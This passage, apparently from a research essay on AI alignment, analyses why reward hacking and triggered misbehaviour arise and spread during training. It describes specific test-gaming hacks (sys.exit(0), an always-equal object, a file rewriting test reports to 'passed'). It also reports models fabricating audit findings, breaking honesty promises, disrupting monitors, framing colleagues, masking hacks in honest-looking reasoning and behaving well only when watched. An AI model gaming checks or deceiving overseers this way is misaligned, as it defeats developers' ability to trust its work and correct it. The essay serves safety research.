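The two explanations overlap, because a persona can be the routine that a cue triggers. Learned cues would then determine when the model writes like a villain, and pretraining would determine what a villain writes. The explanations differ on which new cues should trigger the behavior. If the trigger depends on surface similarity, cues that share words or formatting with the training data should work. If the model infers a character, cues that imply the same kind of speaker should work, regardless of wording.

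There is some evidence for each side. Clarke and colleagues found that a small image classifier also learned a hidden trigger only after they added clean examples. The classifier only sorts handwritten digits and has no characters to infer, so contrast between cues must be enough to create a trigger. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, a model trained under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character sometimes called itself Hitler even when told never to adopt one. The phrase shared by the two instructions explains this more easily than an inference about what the instruction means. But neither result explains why a narrow habit brings related behaviors with it, and the persona explanation explains this well.

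Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with both explanations, though they seem to support the persona one. They trained 120 models on four habits, each under one of 15 system prompts. A habit usually spread less if its training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from where they were without a system prompt. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the habit was confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues interpret the distance as a difference in persona, but they measured it from the model's average activations over 10,000 web texts, and those averages could reflect anything a system prompt changes. The correlation might therefore be a generalization gradient measured inside the model.

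A better test would vary wording and character separately. Researchers could train a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe ones, then ask it some questions that mention fish without suggesting a malicious speaker, and others that suggest a malicious speaker without mentioning fish or food. They would also need to ask the model the same questions before this training, since the second kind might bring out bad answers anyway. If training increased bad answers mostly on the fish questions, surface cues would be the main trigger. If the increase was mostly on the other questions, that would favor an inferred character.

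If Nerdy training shifted the Assistant's character, ChatGPT should have become more playful and more enthusiastic about science even without the Nerdy prompt, including in ways the reward never favored. Only mentions of goblins and other creatures should have spread if training just made a few words more common. OpenAI also found raccoons and pigeons, but this doesn't settle the question, because the reward may have favored those words too. Comparing responses from versions of the model saved before and after the training, with creature words removed, would show whether anything else about its style changed.

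## Is reward hacking a trigger problem?

OpenAI designed its Nerdy reward to encourage a playful style, and the model earned some of that reward by mentioning goblins. This was a mostly harmless case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

Much of the research on reward hacking uses programming tasks, where a hack is easy to recognize. Suppose a model has to write a Python function that finds the shortest route across a map. A test script runs the function and compares its results with the right answers. The training software gives a reward if the script ends with exit code 0, the usual sign that a program finished without an error. The model can write a function that calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the script with code 0 before any results are compared, and the software still gives the reward.

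In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built training tasks that allowed this hack and two others. In the second hack, the function returns an object that Python treats as equal to everything, so every comparison succeeds. In the third, the model adds a file that changes the test report to "passed".

### Three explanations

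One explanation for reward hacking is that the grader, such as the test script or reward model that assigns the reward, overrates some outputs, and training leads the model to them. Another is that the model already knew the hack from pretraining, and reward tied it to cues such as visible tests. The model may also have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the task is.

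All three explanations can be true of the same model, but they predict different behavior after training. If the grader's flaw is the whole problem, repairing it and continuing to train should end the hacking. A model that has learned to use a particular hack when it sees tests should keep trying it, even after reading a note that the hack no longer works. A model that pursues reward should drop the hack after reading the note. But if another file showed that the grader favored long comments, that model should fill its code with them, even if comments had never increased its reward.

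### Outputs that fool the grader

A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, so it can overrate an unusual one, much as a gull chick overrates a striped rod. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the result, reward overoptimization, as when the reward model's scores keep improving while the responses stop improving or get worse. It credits Gao and others, who studied the problem earlier in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

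This can happen even with a very good grader. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses exactly right, and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One response in 10,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 6, although its real quality is −2. Someone samples a number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses sampled | Average score of the one kept | Its average quality |
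|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 5.21 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

Choosing the highest-scoring response works well with up to 1,000 samples. With 10,000, the top score is higher still, but the chosen response is hardly better than a random one. A developer who read 300 random responses would have a 97 percent chance of missing the reward-hacking trick. Reinforcement learning can reach this failure faster than sampling alone, because each time the trick earns a reward, the update makes it more common.

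The comparison with supernormal stimuli fails in one important way, because a beer bottle attracts beetles by accident, whereas training repeatedly searches for outputs that score well. Training can therefore find flaws that an animal's surroundings would rarely expose. The trained model is more like a cuckoo chick, and the grader like its host, because selection favors cuckoos that get more food from their hosts.

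The comparison also fits learned graders better than test scripts. Calling `sys.exit(0)` stops a test script from measuring the program, rather than exaggerating any feature of a correct one.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior, and some of its outputs earned higher rewards than they deserved. They first tried two rewards that judged each investigation by itself. One scored how concerning the findings were, and the other depended on a behavior the researchers had planted in the target model. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

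Rosu and Wang then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target. This method was harder to exploit, possibly because a dramatic tone gives no advantage when both investigations have it. They also needed to include harmless targets, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. With both changes, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never flagged a harmless target.

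An experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), which Zhong calls a toy project, comes closer to an exaggerated cue. Qwen3.5-2B had to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and GRPO used that rating as the reward for the answer. The rating was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly push the ratings up. The model's behavior varied widely across the 60 runs. In one run, it began announcing that its answer was a complete draft and "a full Band 10/10". Such praise often accompanies good work in ordinary text, which may be why the model gave high ratings to answers that contained it, even though it had written the praise itself.

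If the grader is the problem, developers should fix it. They can have it compare responses, or add cases in which the exaggerated answer is wrong. They should also read the highest-scoring outputs, where a rare trick that raises scores will be more common than in a random sample.

### A hack the model already knew

`sys.exit(0)` is an ordinary Python command, and a model trained on large amounts of code has probably seen it often. During reinforcement learning, the model may therefore only have to learn when to use it. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested two ways of teaching this to four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family.

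In one version, the system prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most training settings. In the other, the prompt did not mention the hacks, but the researchers had fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described them.

The documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models mentioned one of the specific hacks 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent before fine-tuning. But they used the hacks extremely rarely on programming tasks without hints. Reinforcement learning then made hacking common in both Olmo models, as the retuning hypothesis predicts.

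Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone. They apparently could have, because all four models learned when a configuration mistake led the researchers to train them with both the documents and the prompt. The GPT-OSS models probably failed because they hardly ever tried a hack without the prompt. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight contain a hack that GRPO could reinforce, compared with 6.2 percent of groups of 64. Golechha and colleagues did have to use larger groups in the runs without hints. They also chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent, so honest attempts seldom competed with the hack.

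A language model's habits at the start of reinforcement learning may determine which strategy comes to dominate. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which the strategies a language model already favors gain the most from training. Geodesic therefore studies what models have learned from pretraining, mid-training and demonstrations before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

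Some evidence from larger models suggests that the trigger might be a cue that the task can be hacked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. But that cue is much more abstract than a visible test file, so the result also fits a model that has learned to pursue reward.

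Some reward hacks don't look like stock routines. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Even if its base model could do each step, it may not have been able to combine them into a working attack. Reinforcement learning might have built this hack by joining older routines.

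A developer who suspects that a hack is a routine the model already knows should look for rare instances of it before reinforcement learning starts, when it is easiest to stop. A hack that works is rewarded, so it gets stronger with every round of training, unlike the rubbing by which the Brelands' raccoon lost its food. Removing descriptions of hacks from the training data could help, but probably not with a command as common as `sys.exit(0)`. Once the model has learned to hack when it sees tests, it needs practice on tasks with visible tests where hacking scores badly.

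### Learning to pursue the reward itself

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can get high rewards without doing this. It might have learned good programming habits, or even an effective hack, without representing why they are rewarded.

If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer behaves the same as one that follows the grader, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Researchers can't solve this just by putting a statement about the grader in the prompt. In one of their tests, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

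They therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as textbooks and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only these preferences and never what AI models do, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

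Both copies then wrote code for tasks that didn't mention these preferences. If the first used the compact form in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The researchers mostly measured the gap in log-odds, because a style a model already uses 95 percent of the time can increase by at most 5 percentage points.

The two parties needed to have conflicting preferences, because in early tests with only one party, a model that learned what the law preferred inferred that OpenAI's leadership wanted the same. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

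They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

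In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each set of documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Switching which preference the documents gave the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version's 87 percent is close to its rate before it read any documents, so the first set did not make it more dishonest. But after reading that the grader preferred honesty, the late version mostly kept its promise.

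Training a model to hack had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, such training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that a model that learns particular hacks can also become more generally inclined to do what the grader rewards.

The evidence has limits. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they may differ from the model OpenAI released, and the tests mostly cover programming. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something specific to OpenAI's models.

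Reward-seeking can itself be a routine with a trigger. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. This fits the definition of a cognitive pattern quoted in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026): a computation that influences an AI's actions and that particular contexts can activate. On this view, the trigger is a task that looks graded, and the routine is to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. A model may use a known hack where it doesn't work, but this routine is more flexible because it can produce a different hack for each grader.

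### Does more varied training help?

More varied training should stop a model from tying a hack to an accidental cue. But it may also favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task.

Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread, leads to the prediction that more varied training should favor strategies that work across many tasks, given the same amount of computation. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 100,000 attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick for that task can get as much practice as a general habit of reasoning about graders. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be practiced in at most 1,000 attempts, while the general habit can be practiced in all 100,000.

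*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with its toy model. Reward-seeking that is rare at the start can still become dominant if training includes enough kinds of task, and the rarer it is, the more kinds it needs. This requires that reasoning about the grader raises the reward on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One reader objected that such reasoning has a drawback, and that it may add nothing if the model must learn each task's own skill anyway.

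Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work everywhere, including trying to do what the user asked and, as another reader pointed out, arithmetic. Varied training can favor general strategies over narrow ones, but it can't favor either serving the user or serving the grader over the other unless the two sometimes conflict. When they conflict because the grader is flawed, reward favors serving the grader, so varied training is safest when the graders are good.

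The prediction matters because developers are quickly adding variety to the tasks they train on. According to the research organization Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for reasoning began with math and programming in OpenAI's o1, and labs have since expanded the range of tasks. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

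### From hacking to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of hacks and trained it on some of the company's own programming tasks. According to Golechha and colleagues, models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. Training on insecure code can cause similar emergent misalignment, but here the misalignment arose from reward.

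In their hacking experiments, Golechha and colleagues tried to repeat the result with open models to see whether it would hold outside Anthropic. They found some of the same spread, but not consistently. The table shows how often the models that had learned to hack from documents alone gave misaligned responses.

| Model | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
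| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The models rarely gave bad answers to general questions, so most of the effect comes from one or two tests. To find out how much of the effect was due to hacking, the researchers trained other copies on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison copy. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison copy had also drifted toward misalignment.

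Some of the misalignment can also arise before any reinforcement learning. Training on documents about hacks was enough to make Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned, though MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this effect in their model.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker spread. With only three hacks available, a model can memorize them without learning anything general about cheating. Open models may also have a less settled Assistant character. If misconduct spreads because the model infers that this character is bad, as the persona explanation holds, it should spread less in a model whose character is weakly defined. Misconduct may also spread less in these models whatever the training, since training Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its misalignment by only about 4 percentage points.

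In a few runs with a stronger KL penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning unexpectedly described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A developer checking for hacking by reading this reasoning would have missed it. The researchers also saw less misalignment in these runs, but they did not repeat them enough to be sure of either effect.

Safety training may not fix the problem. After Anthropic's model had learned to hack, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained it further with human feedback. It then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. The training had evidently made good behavior depend on the chat setting. Dubiński and colleagues count this as an early case of conditional misalignment.

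### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what triggers a behavior. During training, the developer tells the model that the unwanted behavior is allowed, or even asks for it, then leaves this instruction out when people use the model. A dog owner could do something similar by saying "speak" before every bark that earns a treat. If it works, the dog learns to bark on command rather than at every visitor.

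A calculation with odds shows why this might work. Suppose a model hacks 1 percent of the time, and training raises this to 90 percent. The odds of hacking rise from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. If the whole change carries over to other situations, a 1 percent rate of misbehavior there would also rise to 90 percent. Now suppose an instruction that permits hacking raises the starting rate to 60 percent. Training then has to multiply the odds by only 6 to reach 90 percent. Without the instruction, that sixfold increase in the odds would raise a 1 percent rate to about 6 percent.

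*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) demonstrates the effect with two harmless habits. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model still learned to write in capitals but largely didn't learn to answer in Spanish as a general habit.

Results for reward hacking are mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the spread of misalignment in Anthropic's training. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with Olmo 7B, from forbidding hacks to asking for them. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest when the prompt asked for it. But the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues, which the method is supposed to reduce. They ran each prompt only once, with a KL penalty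 that may have weakened the spread of misalignment overall, so this is weak evidence against the method.

A more serious problem is that the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of responses to prompts with the answer format used in training. When the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time without a system prompt. With the training prompt, the rate was nearly 100 percent.

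Other prompts also worked as triggers. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, suppressed the behavior in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of an inoculation prompt therefore matters a great deal, and nobody can reliably predict which wording is safe.

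The trigger can even have the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers framed the questions as class material and said the answers would not intentionally contain errors, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o, trained on the same insecure code, barely showed the effect.

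All these side effects come from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may produce fewer, because it trains the model on its own responses, and doing so weakened such triggers in some models. Dubiński and colleagues also found that including written reasoning in the training data reduced conditional misalignment but did not remove it. Developers who use inoculation prompting should therefore test the model with the training instruction, with similar wording and with its opposite, as well as with no instruction.

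### Remedies for a model that pursues reward

If a model has learned to pursue reward, fixing the grader can remove the incentive for a particular hack without changing what the model pursues. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker earns full reward if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, so training does not penalize it. Punishing bad behavior may only teach the model what graders check. The model could then score well in safety tests and behave differently when it predicts that it is not being checked.

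Some proposals aim to make such a motive less dangerous, on the assumption that flawed rewards may produce it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving a model a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that any hacking strengthens that motive rather than something worse, such as a desire for long-term power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a model what it seeks when that requires few resources, as long as developers don't catch it acting dangerously. The model would then gain less from working against them.

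Both proposals depend on knowing what the model pursues. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is one of several similar motives, each with different risks. A model that aimed to influence its future training, for example, might not be satisfied with a high score on the current task.

A developer could use the paired documents to test such remedies by measuring how much the model's behavior depends on what the grader supposedly rewards, before and after applying the remedy. This dependence should shrink if the model has come to follow its users. If the model has only become better at guessing what graders want, its ordinary scores could improve without the dependence shrinking.
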